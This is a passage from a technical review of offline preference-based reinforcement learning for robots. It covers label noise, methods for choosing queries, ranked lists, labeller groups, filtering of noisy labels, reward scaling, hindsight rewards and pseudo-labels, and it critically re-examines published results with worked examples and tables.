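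If the flip rate e is known, a team can include it in the loss by comparing the answers with (1 − 2e)P + e instead of the predicted probability P. The network can then represent a clear preference with a large difference in reward, because the formula already accounts for the answers that still disagree. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017, assuming that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time. Half of those random answers are right, so the flip rate is 5 percent.

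### How noisy real answers are

That 10 percent was an assumption, and there are few measurements of label noise from robot clips. Kim, Lee and colleagues cite B-Pref to support the claim that human labels are noisy, but B-Pref gives rules for scripted labellers and doesn't report error rates measured in people.

Yang, Hsu and colleagues examined two sets of human labels that Kim, Park and colleagues had collected for *Preference Transformer*. Both sets concern Adroit, a simulated hand that has to turn a pen to a target position. The recordings in *pen-human* are human demonstrations, and those in *pen-cloned* come from a policy trained by imitation. The labels contradicted the environment reward in 60 percent of comparisons on pen-human and 55 percent on pen-cloned.

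Both contradiction rates are above the 50 percent that guessing would give, but with only 100 comparisons in each set, neither differs clearly from guessing. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 50 to 69 percent for pen-human and from 45 to 64 percent for pen-cloned. Ties could also matter, and Yang, Hsu and colleagues don't say how they counted them. If 20 of the 100 answers on pen-human were ties and all counted as contradictions, the remaining 80 would split evenly between agreements and contradictions.

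The percentages don't support the conclusion of Yang, Hsu and colleagues, who call the contradictions noise and name label quality as the main limit on their method's performance with the hand. Random flips alone can push disagreement above one half only by chance. A true rate of 60 percent would mean that the labellers were following some other criterion or that somebody had recorded the answers backwards.

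The environment reward is sparse, so a clip in which the pen rests at the target throughout earns more than one in which the hand skilfully turns it there at the end. Someone judging skill could reasonably prefer the second clip, and that answer would contradict the environment reward without being label noise.

Trained on these labels, Yang, Hsu and colleagues' method scored 70 on pen-human and 89 on pen-cloned. Those scores would be surprising if the labels were mostly backwards and the policy depended on them, but imitation could account for much of the performance, especially where the recordings are human demonstrations. A run on the same data with a trivial reward would help separate the two explanations.

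Papers also cite a rate of disagreement between labellers, often about one in four, that comes from work on language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* that their labellers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time when comparing pieces of text. They compared this with the 73 percent agreement between researchers in earlier work on summaries by Stiennon and colleagues. Neither figure measures how reliably people compare three-second clips of a hopping robot.

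A disagreement rate also differs from a flip rate. If two people share a criterion and each flips answers independently at rate e, they will disagree on a clear pair with probability 2e(1 − e). A disagreement rate of 27 percent therefore corresponds to a flip rate of about 16 percent, or less if some of the disagreement comes from different tastes.

The same formula lets a team measure label noise directly with little extra labeling. The team can show one person some pairs twice, well apart and with the sides swapped. If 10 percent of that person's answers are random flips, about 18 percent of the repeated pairs will get different answers. If 20 percent are, about 32 percent will. This method can't detect a criterion that the person applies consistently but the researchers didn't intend.

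### Random pairs or chosen ones

When the number of answers is limited, asking about pairs whose outcome the network can already predict seems wasteful. Shin and colleagues tested this with seven reward networks, each of which predicts the preferred segment in every candidate pair. If a fraction p of the networks predict segment A, the disagreement is p(1 − p), which is highest when the predictions split evenly and zero when they are unanimous. The researchers began with five random pairs in the mazes and added one chosen pair per round; for halfcheetah, they began with 50 and added ten per round.

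The scripted labeller made no mistakes. The policy scores below are scaled so that random actions score 0 and AWR with the environment reward scores 100. Accuracy is the share of unseen comparisons predicted correctly after ten rounds.

| Dataset | Policy, random pairs | Policy, disagreement | Accuracy, random pairs | Accuracy, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 86.7% | 91.6% |
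| maze2d-medium | 71.6 | 86.4 | 68.6% | 78.3% |
| halfcheetah-random | 96.1 | 113.7 | 87.3% | 94.2% |
| flow-merge-random | 110.1 | 89.0 | 84.1% | 88.1% |
| kitchen-complete | 79.6 | 105.0 | 97.8% | 98.6% |

Shin and colleagues write that disagreement beat random choice on all five tasks, but in their own results for flow-merge, pairs chosen by disagreement produced a worse policy than random pairs, despite producing a more accurate reward network. Each policy score is an average of only three runs, so any single difference could be due to chance. The advantage also depends on the policy algorithm. With CQL in place of AWR, random pairs beat disagreement on both mazes, 87.0 to 54.8 on the small one and 41.1 to 33.1 on the medium one.

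The benefit of using disagreement to choose pairs also depends on how many random pairs come first. On halfcheetah-random, it helped most after 50. With 25, the networks were probably too poorly trained for their disagreements to be informative, and with 100 they had already learned most of what they needed from the random pairs.

A vote also has a weakness that doesn't show when labels are perfect. Suppose four networks give A a 51 percent chance and three give it 49 percent. The vote is split as evenly as possible, although all seven networks agree that the pair is nearly a tie. If four networks instead say 95 percent and three say 5 percent, the vote is the same, but an answer would rule out some of the networks. *Information gain*, the other selection rule that Shin and colleagues tried, distinguishes these cases. It is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty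 of the individual predictions, which is about 0.0002 for the first pair and 0.49 for the second.

People are also least consistent on near-ties, so choosing comparisons by disagreement can use up the budget on the noisiest questions. When Choi and colleagues added disagreement to their own method, it helped on two tasks and hurt on a third, and they suspect that it kept picking segments too similar to tell apart. Whether information gain does better depends on the policy algorithm, even with perfect labels. With AWR, information gain scored below disagreement on both mazes. On maze2d-medium, it produced the more accurate network, at 82 percent, but the policy scored only 71. With CQL, it scored higher than disagreement on both, by 100.4 to 54.8 on the small maze and 115.4 to 33.1 on the medium one.

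Shin and colleagues also recruited six people to teach the ball a goal in the medium maze. Retraining seven networks after every answer would have kept the participants waiting, so each person answered 100 random comparisons in advance. The researchers then trained the networks on 15 of these, picked either at random or by how much the networks disagreed.

| Labels | 15 random pairs | 15 chosen by disagreement |
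|---|---|---|
| Average over six people | 119.8 | 117.3 |
| All 600 answers pooled | 122.5 | 122.6 |

Training on the environment reward gave a return of 134.6. Random choice did better than disagreement for four of the six people, worse for one, and equally well for one. Shin and colleagues think a pool of 100 answers leaves too little to choose from. They may be right, but even with all 600 answers pooled, disagreement only matched random choice.

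The human answers themselves gave more encouraging results. Random actions earned 44.8 in this maze, and AWR trained on trivial rewards had scored lower. Fifteen human answers to random questions closed about 83 percent of the gap between the random-action score and the score from training on the environment reward. Human noise evidently didn't prevent learning on this task, where the criterion was simple and the participants knew the goal.

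### Ranked lists

Another way to learn more from a limited number of comparisons is to build on earlier answers. Choi and colleagues keep a list of segments in order of preference, with tied segments in the same group. To add a new segment, they ask a person to compare it with one from the middle of the list. If the person prefers the new segment, the search continues in the upper half, and if not, in the lower half. If the person rates the two as equal, the new segment joins the other's group and the search ends.

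Once the list is complete, any two segments in it form a labelled pair. Choi and colleagues start a new list after every 100 answers. Each answer then yields about 11 pairs on average, so 500 answers produce more than 5,600. These pairs are less varied than independent ones, because the lists contain only about 240 segments, while 500 independent pairs would contain 1,000.

The extra pairs all follow from the same 500 answers, so they add no new evidence. They help by showing the network how segments compare with many others. If A beats B and B beats C, the network also has to separate A from C, and it can do so most easily by giving A a clearly higher reward than C. This requires *transitivity*, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, which isn't always true of people's preferences.

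One wrong answer can produce many wrong pairs, which can't happen when pairs are labeled independently. Suppose a list has 15 groups, ordered from worst to best, and a new segment belongs between groups 12 and 13. The first question compares it with group 8. If the person wrongly calls the new segment worse, the search moves to groups 1 to 7. Correct answers from then on move the segment up until it ends between groups 7 and 8. It now ranks below groups 8 to 12 when it should rank above them. If each group has five segments, the one wrong answer has produced 25 wrong pairs. Later segments may also be compared with the misplaced one.

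Errors late in the search do much less harm, because they move a segment by only a group or so. Close comparisons tend to come late, and an attentive but inconsistent person errs most on these. Random flips do more harm to a list because they are as likely on the first question as on the last. With a flip rate of 10 percent, a segment that needs four comparisons has a 66 percent chance of being placed without a flip. With a flip rate of 20 percent, the chance is 41 percent.

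The experiments suggest that the benefits of lists outweigh this damage. When Choi and colleagues flipped up to 30 percent of the scripted answers, performance fell less with lists than with independent pairs. On lever-pull, a list built with 30 percent of answers flipped even beat independent pairs with none flipped. Lists probably tolerate wrong answers better partly because each segment enters many comparisons, most of which stay correct when the segment is slightly misplaced.

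Not all of the method's success comes from the lists. Choi and colleagues also replaced the exponential in the Bradley–Terry formula with the summed reward itself, kept positive, so that the probability of preferring A is R(A) / (R(A) + R(B)). These are the success rates in percent with 500 answers:

| Task | Independent pairs, exponential | Lists, exponential | Independent pairs, linear | Lists, linear |
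|---|---|---|---|---|
| box-close | 10.3 | 22.7 | 11.3 | 51.5 |
| dial-turn | 50.2 | 65.9 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| lever-pull | 50.5 | 57.9 | 70.2 | 95.7 |

The linear formula accounts for almost all of the improvement on dial-turn, while on box-close neither change is enough alone. Coarse answers also reduce the advantage of lists. When the researchers doubled the reward difference below which the script answered "equal", lists did no better than independent pairs with the linear formula on a button-pressing task.

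In a test with real answers, one of the researchers gave 200 for each method on another button-pressing dataset. With the linear formula, the policy succeeded 91 percent of the time with lists and 43 percent with independent pairs, though the result for independent pairs varied widely between runs. The test was also a favourable case, because all the answers came from one person who knew the method.

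Building a list also requires one person to be available throughout, because each question depends on the last answer. Several people can't share the work on one list, and a team can't build lists from a public set of unrelated pairs. When Yang, Hsu and colleagues applied the method to the 100 fixed comparisons for the pen tasks, it scored 5 and 14, and they attributed the low scores to the lack of repeated segments.

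### Choosing questions for the policy's sake

Selecting comparisons by disagreement or information gain is meant to make the reward function accurate, but a policy doesn't need it to be accurate everywhere. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four actions. Two of them end the episode, and their rewards are very uncertain, between −1 and 1. The other two give no immediate reward but lead to states with a high return. A rule that selects comparisons by reward uncertainty would choose the first two actions, although a good policy would never take either.

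OPRIDE therefore looks for disagreement about long-run value. After each answer it trains several reward networks, and then a value function for each of them with an offline algorithm such as IQL. For two value functions V and W, and two recorded segments A and B, it computes

|(V(A) − W(A)) − (V(B) − W(B))|

and asks about the pair for which this is largest. If V puts the segments at 10 and 4 while W puts them at 5 and 9, the result is |5 − (−5)| = 10, and an answer would favour one function over the other. If W puts them at 5 and −1 instead, the result is 0. The two functions then differ only by a constant, which no comparison can settle.

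Yang, Hu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing just ten questions per task, with the same policy training afterwards. These are the normalised scores on robot-arm tasks:

| Task | Random | Reward disagreement | Value disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| bin-picking | 71.9 | 78.5 | 93.3 |
| button-press-wall | 77.2 | 67.4 | 77.7 |
| door-close | 72.3 | 88.3 | 94.8 |
| faucet-close | 59.4 | 48.7 | 73.1 |
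| peg-insert-side | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 |
| reach | 83.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| sweep | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 |

The average scores are 58 for random questions, 57 for reward disagreement and 83 for value disagreement. Reward disagreement therefore did no better than random questions overall, and most of OPRIDE's advantage comes from two tasks. The result on the sweep task is the most convincing, because Yang, Hu and colleagues also trained on a reward of zero there and scored 29. Ten random questions did not improve on that score, while ten well-chosen ones raised it to 78.5. On another task, push, OPRIDE scored 59.1 and a zero reward scored 57.5, so we can learn little about the questions from that result.

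The method trains value functions between questions. This takes even longer than training reward networks, which Shin and colleagues already found too slow for a live session. Sharing most of the layers between networks reduces the computation. The labeller also needs to be accurate, because with only ten answers, one mistake makes a tenth of the data wrong.

OPRIDE's questions are also limited to recorded behaviour. Yang, Hu and colleagues bound how far the final policy falls short of the best one. One part of the bound shrinks as the dataset grows, and another shrinks as the number of answers grows. Restricting the questions to recorded segments adds a further term, which becomes large if a good policy would often visit states that are rare in the recordings.

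Sim-OPRL, from *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* by Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), gets around this restriction by simulating its clips. It fits a model of the environment to the offline dataset and uses the model to simulate policies that might be optimal, given the answers so far. A person then compares simulated trajectories whose ranking is still uncertain. These comparisons can include a stitched route that no recording contains. If the model is wrong, however, the person may end up judging movements that the real robot could never make. Sim-OPRL guards against this by applying pessimism where the data support the model poorly, while still choosing comparisons whose outcome is uncertain.

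### Several people with different criteria

Adding labellers yields more answers, but disagreement between them can look exactly like noise. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer a fast gait and 40 percent a steady one, and nobody makes a mistake. Their pooled answers favour the fast segment 60 percent of the time, so the fitted difference is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. A single person with a clear preference for speed and a flip rate of 40 percent would give the same result. The team can tell the two cases apart only if it records who gave each answer.

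PREC, the method of Kim, Lee and colleagues, uses this information to sort people into groups. It first trains a network on the recordings, without labels, to predict how each action changes the state. Several small reward networks, one per group, take this network's internal features as input. Training alternates between assigning each user to the reward network that best predicts that user's labels and retraining each reward network on its group. Users from other groups also count, with a weight of 0.05, so that a small group's network isn't trained on only a handful of labels.

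Choosing between existing reward networks takes far fewer labels than fitting a new one. If one network gives a user's labels a typical probability of 0.7 and another gives them 0.6, then 50 labels are about 2,200 times more likely under the first network, since (0.7 / 0.6)⁵⁰ ≈ 2,200.

Kim, Lee and colleagues tested PREC on 30 scripted users, who each labelled 50 clips and gave different weights to features such as steadiness, regular gait and energy use. The researchers measured the groups with a silhouette score, which is near 1 when groups are compact and well separated and near 0 when they overlap. With five groups, PREC scored 0.54 and the best alternative scored 0.27, even though the alternative had access to the features the users were judging. With two groups, the scores were 0.64 and 0.62. In a separate test, policies trained for three or five groups generally served the users better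 than one shared policy or 30 individual ones, including at both noise levels.

All the users were scripted, and their preferences were fixed mixtures of three features. Grouping also requires choosing the number of groups in advance. Too few groups would merge people who want different things, while too many would leave each group short of labels, which is the problem grouping is meant to solve.

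### Filtering out suspect labels

RIME, by Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), uses the reward network's loss on each label to find and discard wrong answers during live training. If the loss on correct labels never exceeds 0.1, the network gives the correct answer a probability of at least exp(−0.1), or 0.905, and the wrong answer at most 0.095. A flipped label then has a loss of at least −ln 0.095, or about 2.35, so a threshold between 0.1 and 2.35 would perfectly separate correct labels from flipped ones.

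Real losses are messier, so RIME adds a margin to its threshold that starts wide and narrows during training. It trains on labels whose loss is below the threshold and sets aside the rest, except that it reverses and uses any label to which the network gives less than about a one in a thousand chance. RIME also starts from a reward network already trained on an exploration bonus, so that its early judgements of labels are less arbitrary.

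Yang, Hsu and colleagues classify RIME as an online method, and its filter depends on that setting. In online training, new comparisons keep arriving, and the network's first prediction for each one is a fair test because it hasn't trained on the answer. With a fixed set, the network trains repeatedly on the same few hundred labels. Early on, it gives most answers a probability near one half, so correct and flipped labels both have a loss of about 0.69. Later it may have memorised the flipped labels, so their loss is low too.

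A team could split the labels into parts and check each part with a network trained on the others. This makes the test fair again, but a network trained on so few labels predicts poorly. With random pairs on maze2d-medium, Shin and colleagues' network predicted 69 percent of unseen comparisons correctly. Suppose a filter with that accuracy checks 100 labels, ten of them wrong, and removes every label that disagrees with its prediction. It will remove about seven of the wrong labels and about 28 of the right ones. A live system could collect 35 new labels to replace them, but an offline team would have only the remaining 65.

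Filtering also favours whatever the network learned first. If most of the early comparisons favour speed, correct answers about unsteady landings will look like mistakes, and removing them makes the network more confident that only speed matters. For a small fixed set, it may be safer to estimate the flip rate from repeated questions and include it in the loss, which limits the influence of wrong answers without discarding any labels.

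## Fitting a reward to a few hundred comparisons

Estimating the flip rate limits the damage from wrong answers. But even 100 correct answers determine only a small part of the reward function, and the rest depends on the network's design and the details of its training.

### How little the answers determine

A choice between two segments carries at most one bit of information, so 100 comparisons carry at most 100 bits, or about 158 if people can also declare a tie. Even just labeling each of a million transitions in a dataset as good or bad could take a million bits.

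Each answer sets one condition on the reward, that the preferred segment's total must exceed the other's. Even if people could state the exact difference between the totals, 100 comparisons of 100-step segments would give only 100 equations for the unknown rewards of 20,000 transitions, leaving at least 19,900 degrees of freedom. The network narrows these down by giving similar outputs for similar inputs, and the result also depends on its random starting weights and on when training stops, but none of these has much to do with what the labeller wanted.

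*Argumentative Reward Learning* (Ward, Belardinelli and Toni, 2022) reports a small experiment in which an agent moves up, down, left or right through a square maze towards a goal. The researchers recorded 100 random trajectories of 20 steps each, showed a person videos of pairs of them, and fitted a reward network to 100 of the person's comparisons. The network predicted 80 percent of test comparisons correctly, but it gave high rewards for moving down near the starting point, and the agent learned only to move down. All three training runs with this reward ended at a distance of 0.97 from the goal, on a scale from 0 to 1, while agents trained on the environment reward ended at 0.65. The agents learned through live trials rather than from a fixed dataset, so the fault was probably in the learned reward.

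Ward and colleagues then used the same 100 human answers to label 4,115 pairs. They grouped trajectories that stayed close together at every step, ranked the groups using the answers, and labeled the pairs from that ranking. The network fitted to these pairs predicted 85 percent of test comparisons, and its agent made its way through the maze to a distance of 0.69. The improvement relies on the added assumption that people judge nearby paths alike, which is reasonable in a maze.

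With 200 answers, test accuracy was about 89 percent with or without grouping, yet the agent trained with grouping ended at a distance of 0.50 from the goal and the one trained without it ended at 0.93. Distance is a rough measure, since the route through a maze can lead away from the goal, but a gap that large suggests that test accuracy was a poor guide to behaviour. Grouping isn't a dependable fix, because the agent trained with it ended at 0.97 when answer collection alternated with training.

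### Why the scale of the reward keeps growing

In the earlier example, the rewards total 3.2 for segment A and 2.0 for segment B. If the person preferred A, the loss is 0.26. Multiplying every reward by two doubles the difference between the totals and cuts the loss to 0.09, although the network has learned nothing new about the task. Multiplying by ten cuts the loss almost to zero.

A large network can easily learn to score the preferred segment higher in every one of a few hundred training pairs. Once it does, multiplying all its rewards by a constant greater than one always lowers the loss, so no finite reward function minimises it. In *STAR* (2025), Bai, Zhao and colleagues call the objective ill-posed for this reason and blame it for overconfident rewards that generalise poorly.

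By contrast, scaling up the rewards increases the loss on a misordered pair. If the network scored the preferred segment 1.2 below the other one, doubling the rewards would raise that pair's loss from 1.46 to 2.49. Flipped labels that the network hasn't memorised therefore limit how large the fitted difference can get.

Further training of the reward model strengthens whatever features separate the training pairs, including accidental ones, and this also changes the rewards of transitions that nobody compared. Researchers usually rescale the rewards before training a policy, but this only corrects growth in scale if every reward has grown by the same factor.

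One remedy is to stop training early. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, train for up to 100 passes through the comparisons but stop once the network orders more than 96.8 percent of the training pairs correctly. With their 2000 comparisons, up to 64 pairs can still be out of order, so training ends before increasing the scale of the rewards becomes the only way to reduce the loss. The rule uses only the training pairs, so it can't detect whether the reward works on new ones. A held-out set could, but for a team with 100 comparisons, setting aside 20 would remove a fifth of the training data, and an accuracy of 80 percent on those 20 would still have a margin of error of about 18 points.

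STAR changes the target instead. The network no longer trains towards a probability of 1 for the preferred segment, but towards 1 − ε, where ε is a small number. If D is the preferred segment's total minus the other segment's total, the loss for a pair becomes

ln(1 + exp(−D)) + εD.

The first term is the ordinary loss and the second is a penalty that grows with the difference. The loss is lowest when D = ln((1 − ε) / ε), which is 2.94 for the default ε of 0.05. For the example pair, the two losses are:

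| Rewards multiplied by | Difference D | Ordinary loss | Loss with ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.263 | 0.323 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 0.087 | 0.207 |
| 2.45 | 2.94 | 0.051 | 0.199 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 0.002 | 0.302 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 0.000006 | 0.600 |

In effect, the network trains as if 5 percent of the answers were wrong. Christiano and colleagues' correction for random answers makes a similar assumption, but it adjusts the network's prediction, not the target, so a larger difference still always lowers the loss. A drawback of STAR's cap is that it pulls every clear preference towards the same difference of 2.94, whether the better segment is slightly better or far better.

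The evidence that the cap helps comes from live training with scripted labellers. Removing the cap lowered the return on a running task from 714 to 609, the success rate on opening a window from 65 to 50 percent, and the success rate on pushing an object into a hole from 81 to 60 percent. The first two tasks used 100 comparisons and the third used 4000. The best ε was larger for tasks with fewer comparisons, as one would expect if the cap works by limiting overfitting.

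Bai and colleagues also tested STAR offline, on 12 datasets with the human labels that Kim, Park and colleagues collected. They didn't run an offline version without the cap, and STAR also changes how the policy trains, so the offline scores don't isolate the cap's effect. The published pseudocode even uses the ordinary loss to fit the reward in both the live and offline versions, though this may be an oversight.

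The paper reports a 29.7 percent offline improvement over the state of the art. That figure matches the average improvement across all 12 datasets over Inverse Preference Learning, an older method that derives rewards from a value function (75.7 against 58.4). In the same results, the strongest competitor, Tu and colleagues' DTR, averages 72.9, so the improvement over it is about 4 percent.

### Why learned rewards are nearly flat

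Two segments can have very different total rewards even if their rewards per step are almost the same. For the network to predict a preference with 95 percent confidence, the totals must differ by 2.94. Over 100 steps, that is an average of 0.029 per step. If the network's outputs can range from −1 to 1, as they do in STAR, the average rewards per step in a clearly good segment and a clearly bad one need to differ by only 1.5 percent of that range.

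Tu and colleagues saw this flatness in practice. They trained several reward networks on crowd-sourced comparisons of 200-step segments and plotted the average prediction over the first 100 steps of the lowest-scoring trajectory in halfcheetah-medium-expert. The environment reward varied from step to step, but the learned reward hardly changed. This is only one trajectory, but it suggests that collecting more comparisons does not fully fix the problem, since these networks were trained on 2000.

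Yang, Hsu and colleagues found something similar on two tasks in which a simulated walker must run or flip. They plotted the rewards from a Bradley–Terry fit against the environment reward, and the predictions bunched towards the middle of the range, so the best transitions received too little reward and the worst too much. When they used the fitted reward to specify the task for a pre-trained policy, returns were well below those with the environment reward. They call this reward over-optimisation, but the term doesn't describe the plot well, because the plot shows rewards that were uninformative before any policy had exploited them.

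Long segments make this bunching likely. A running robot's reward varies within each stride, but most of this variation averages out over 100 steps. If the rewards of individual steps were independent with a standard deviation of 1, the average rewards of 100-step segments would have a standard deviation of only 0.1. A network can fit the answers by reproducing these small differences between segments, without learning which moments within a segment were good.

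Rescaling the rewards restores their range but also magnifies their errors. If the useful differences have a spread of 0.02 and the network's errors a spread of 0.01, rescaling the useful differences to a spread of 1 increases the spread of the errors to 0.5. Tu and colleagues saw both effects when they normalised the average of their networks, and overestimated rewards grew the most. They therefore normalise each network's rewards before averaging.

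How researchers process the rewards can change the result as much as the choice of reward model does. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang et al., 2024) repeated the hopper-medium-replay experiment in which a plain reward network had scored 12. With the same human labels and IQL, its plain network scored 64. The paper reports that design choices such as reward normalisation significantly affected performance. The score of 12 is therefore weak evidence that 500 human comparisons are too few for a plain network.

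### Credit for a lucky outcome

Since the Bradley–Terry model adds up the rewards in a segment, it can credit an action for what happened afterwards by luck. Gao and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses between a safe action, which always leads to a neutral ending, and a gamble, which leads to a good ending 10 percent of the time and a bad one otherwise. The safe action is better on average. The labeller makes four comparisons, all without error. In two, the labeller prefers a lucky gamble to the safe action. In the other two, the labeller prefers a lucky gamble to an unlucky one, and the safe action to an unlucky gamble.

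Suppose the model has one reward for each choice and one for each ending, all starting at zero, so every predicted probability is 0.5. In the first training step, with a step size of 1, each answer adds 0.5 to both rewards in the preferred segment and subtracts 0.5 from both rewards in the other.

| Answer | Gamble | Safe action | Good ending | Neutral ending | Bad ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
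| Lucky gamble beats safe action (twice) | +1.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Lucky gamble beats unlucky gamble | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Safe action beats unlucky gamble | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

The model now assigns the gamble a higher reward than the safe action. The gamble pays off three times out of five in the labelled segments, but its true odds are one in ten, and the model can't distinguish a lucky outcome from a good action.

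Policy training can sometimes correct the mistake, because the offline dataset contains the endings at their real frequencies. It would not do so after this first step of reward training, because the gamble is worth 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 1.0 = −0.25 and the safe action is worth −0.5 − 0.5 = −1.0. With more reward training, the rewards for the good and bad endings move further apart, and eventually the safe action is worth more at the real frequencies. Gao and colleagues accept that policy training might still find the right action.

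They fitted 500 neural networks to the four answers, each from a different random starting point. Every network predicted all four answers correctly, but almost half gave the gamble a higher reward than the safe action. Accuracy on those answers therefore could not identify the networks that wrongly preferred the gamble.

Their remedy, Hindsight Preference Learning, gives the reward network a third input besides the state and action, which is a summary of the next few steps in the segment. The network can then learn one reward for a gamble that pays off and another for a gamble that doesn't. The method has three stages:

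1. Train a variational autoencoder on the whole offline dataset, without labels. Its encoder compresses the steps that follow an action into a short vector, and a separate part predicts which vectors are likely, given only the state and action.
2. Fit the reward network to the comparisons, with the encoder supplying the summary of what actually happened next.
3. For each transition in the offline dataset, draw several likely futures and average the rewards the network gives for them.

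For example, if the network gives a lucky gamble a reward of 2 and an unlucky one −1, the gamble's final reward is 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7. The 0.1 is the share of gambles that are lucky in the large unlabelled dataset, so it no longer matters that lucky gambles are over-represented in the comparisons. In the 500 repeated runs, this method consistently gave the safe action the higher reward.

The averaged futures come from whatever the recorded policies did next. If those policies usually acted clumsily after a good action, that action will get a low reward, even if a better policy would have followed it up well. This could work against stitching. How far ahead the summary looks needs tuning. Looking further ahead generally improved performance up to a point, then results fluctuated and fell, probably because long futures are hard to compress accurately.

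### Weighting the steps of a segment

The Preference Transformer of Kim, Park and colleagues starts from a different weakness of the summed reward. People remember striking moments, such as a stumble, and may judge a clip mainly by them, while the ordinary model counts every step equally. Kim, Park and colleagues replace the sum with a weighted one. For a segment with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, the score that enters the Bradley–Terry formula is

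w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H,

where H is the number of steps. Each reward depends on all the steps up to that point, and each weight depends on the entire segment. The network learns both from the comparisons, with no labels for individual moments.

The weights sum to one, so the score is a weighted average of the step rewards. A prediction with 95 percent confidence therefore requires average rewards that differ by 2.94, whereas a plain sum over 100 steps requires a difference of 0.029. This should make the raw rewards much less flat and may explain part of the method's success in experiments that are sensitive to normalisation.

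However, policy training doesn't use the weights, because the network outputs only the reward for each step when it labels the offline dataset. In the gambling example, the network could put nearly all the weight on the ending. The reward for the choice itself would then barely affect any prediction, so reward training would hardly constrain it, but policy training would still use it at full value.

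In the original experiments, which used human labels and IQL, the Preference Transformer averaged 49 on four AntMaze datasets, compared with 20 for a plain network and 59 for the environment reward. On the four hopper and walker2d datasets, the averages were 84, 62 and 84, in the same order. The method had little room to improve on four robot-arm datasets, where the success rates were 75, 73 and 79 percent respectively.

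Gao and colleagues reran the locomotion experiments with their own code and added the two pen datasets. The scores are averages over five runs, and all the comparisons have human labels:

| Dataset | Environment reward | Plain network | Preference Transformer | Hindsight Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay | 97.4 | 64.3 | 77.4 | 83.0 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 107.4 | 86.3 | 78.7 | 104.0 |
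| walker2d-medium-replay | 82.2 | 69.5 | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 111.7 | 90.8 | 102.2 | 108.9 |
| pen-human | 78.5 | 14.1 | 11.2 | 70.9 |
| pen-cloned | 83.4 | 13.8 | 11.9 | 33.1 |

The Preference Transformer's average lead over the plain network on locomotion shrinks from 21 points in the original study to 3 in Gao and colleagues' rerun, and the plain network scores higher on two of the four datasets. Tu and colleagues also compared the two kinds of network and chose the plain one because its performance was more stable. The best evidence for the Preference Transformer is still its AntMaze results, which Gao and colleagues did not rerun.

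Hindsight Preference Learning averages 90 on the locomotion datasets, 9 points above the Preference Transformer. It also does better than the alternatives on most tasks where the comparisons and the training data came from different policies, for instance when people compared medium-expert behaviour but the policy trained on medium behaviour. The method should suit these tasks best, because it takes its futures from the training data.

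The pen results are harder to interpret. On pen-cloned, imitating the preferred segments scored 31, so the score of 33.1 is little evidence of a better reward. On pen-human, imitation scored 36, so 70.9 is a large improvement, although the standard deviation over the five runs was 23. Imitation may explain part of this result, as it may for the method that Yang, Hsu and colleagues trained on the same labels. IQL stays close to the recorded demonstrations when rewards vary little, so averaged rewards may simply do less harm.

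### Pseudo-labels from simulated segments

A team with too few comparisons can try to create more. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this without asking people more questions. It trains a model of the environment on the offline dataset and fits three reward networks to 100 human or scripted comparisons. During policy training, the current policy acts inside the environment model and produces new pairs of segments. The reward networks predict which segment a person would prefer, and these predictions become *pseudo-labels* for further training of the same networks.

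A wrong pseudo-label can reinforce the error that produced it, so LEASE filters out uncertain ones. It keeps a pair only if the networks give the predicted winner an average probability above 0.85 for locomotion or 0.95 for the simulated hand, and the standard deviation of their predictions is below 0.05 or 0.08, depending on the policy algorithm. On three hand-manipulation datasets, the filter raised the average accuracy of the pseudo-labels from 85.4 to 87.4 percent.

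Filtered pseudo-labels helped only slightly, but leaving out the filter made the results worse than using no pseudo-labels. When Liu and colleagues trained on unfiltered pseudo-labels, the predicted rewards shrank into a narrow range and matched the environment reward less well than rewards learned from the original 100 comparisons alone. On halfcheetah-medium-expert with IQL, the policy scored 54.5 with unfiltered pseudo-labels, 59.1 with none and 60.2 with filtered ones.

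Even filtered pseudo-labels contain no new information about what people want. If the networks give a segment a 90 percent chance of being preferred, the pseudo-label records the preference as certain, and training on it pushes their predicted probability closer to 1. The filter also can't remove an error that all three networks share, such as giving higher rewards for moving downwards.

For the policy scores, Liu and colleagues took the first 100 comparisons from a public set of 2000 for each dataset and compared their results with published scores for all 2000. The locomotion labels came from crowd workers. These are some of the normalised scores, averaged over three runs for the two settings with 100 comparisons:

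| Dataset | Algorithm | 2000 comparisons | 100 comparisons | 100 comparisons and pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker2d-medium-expert | CQL | 92.8 | 77.7 | 98.6 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | CQL | 62.7 | 48.3 | 53.2 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | IQL | 91.0 | 59.1 | 60.2 |
| hopper-medium-expert | IQL | 94.3 | 56.0 | 55.9 |
| Average of six locomotion datasets | CQL | 64.5 | 59.4 | 64.4 |
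| Average of six locomotion datasets | IQL | 77.9 | 65.2 | 66.4 |

With CQL, the pseudo-labels appear to make up for the 1900 missing comparisons, though about two thirds of the gain comes from walker2d-medium-expert, where the standard deviation was 18. With IQL, they close only about a tenth of the gap.

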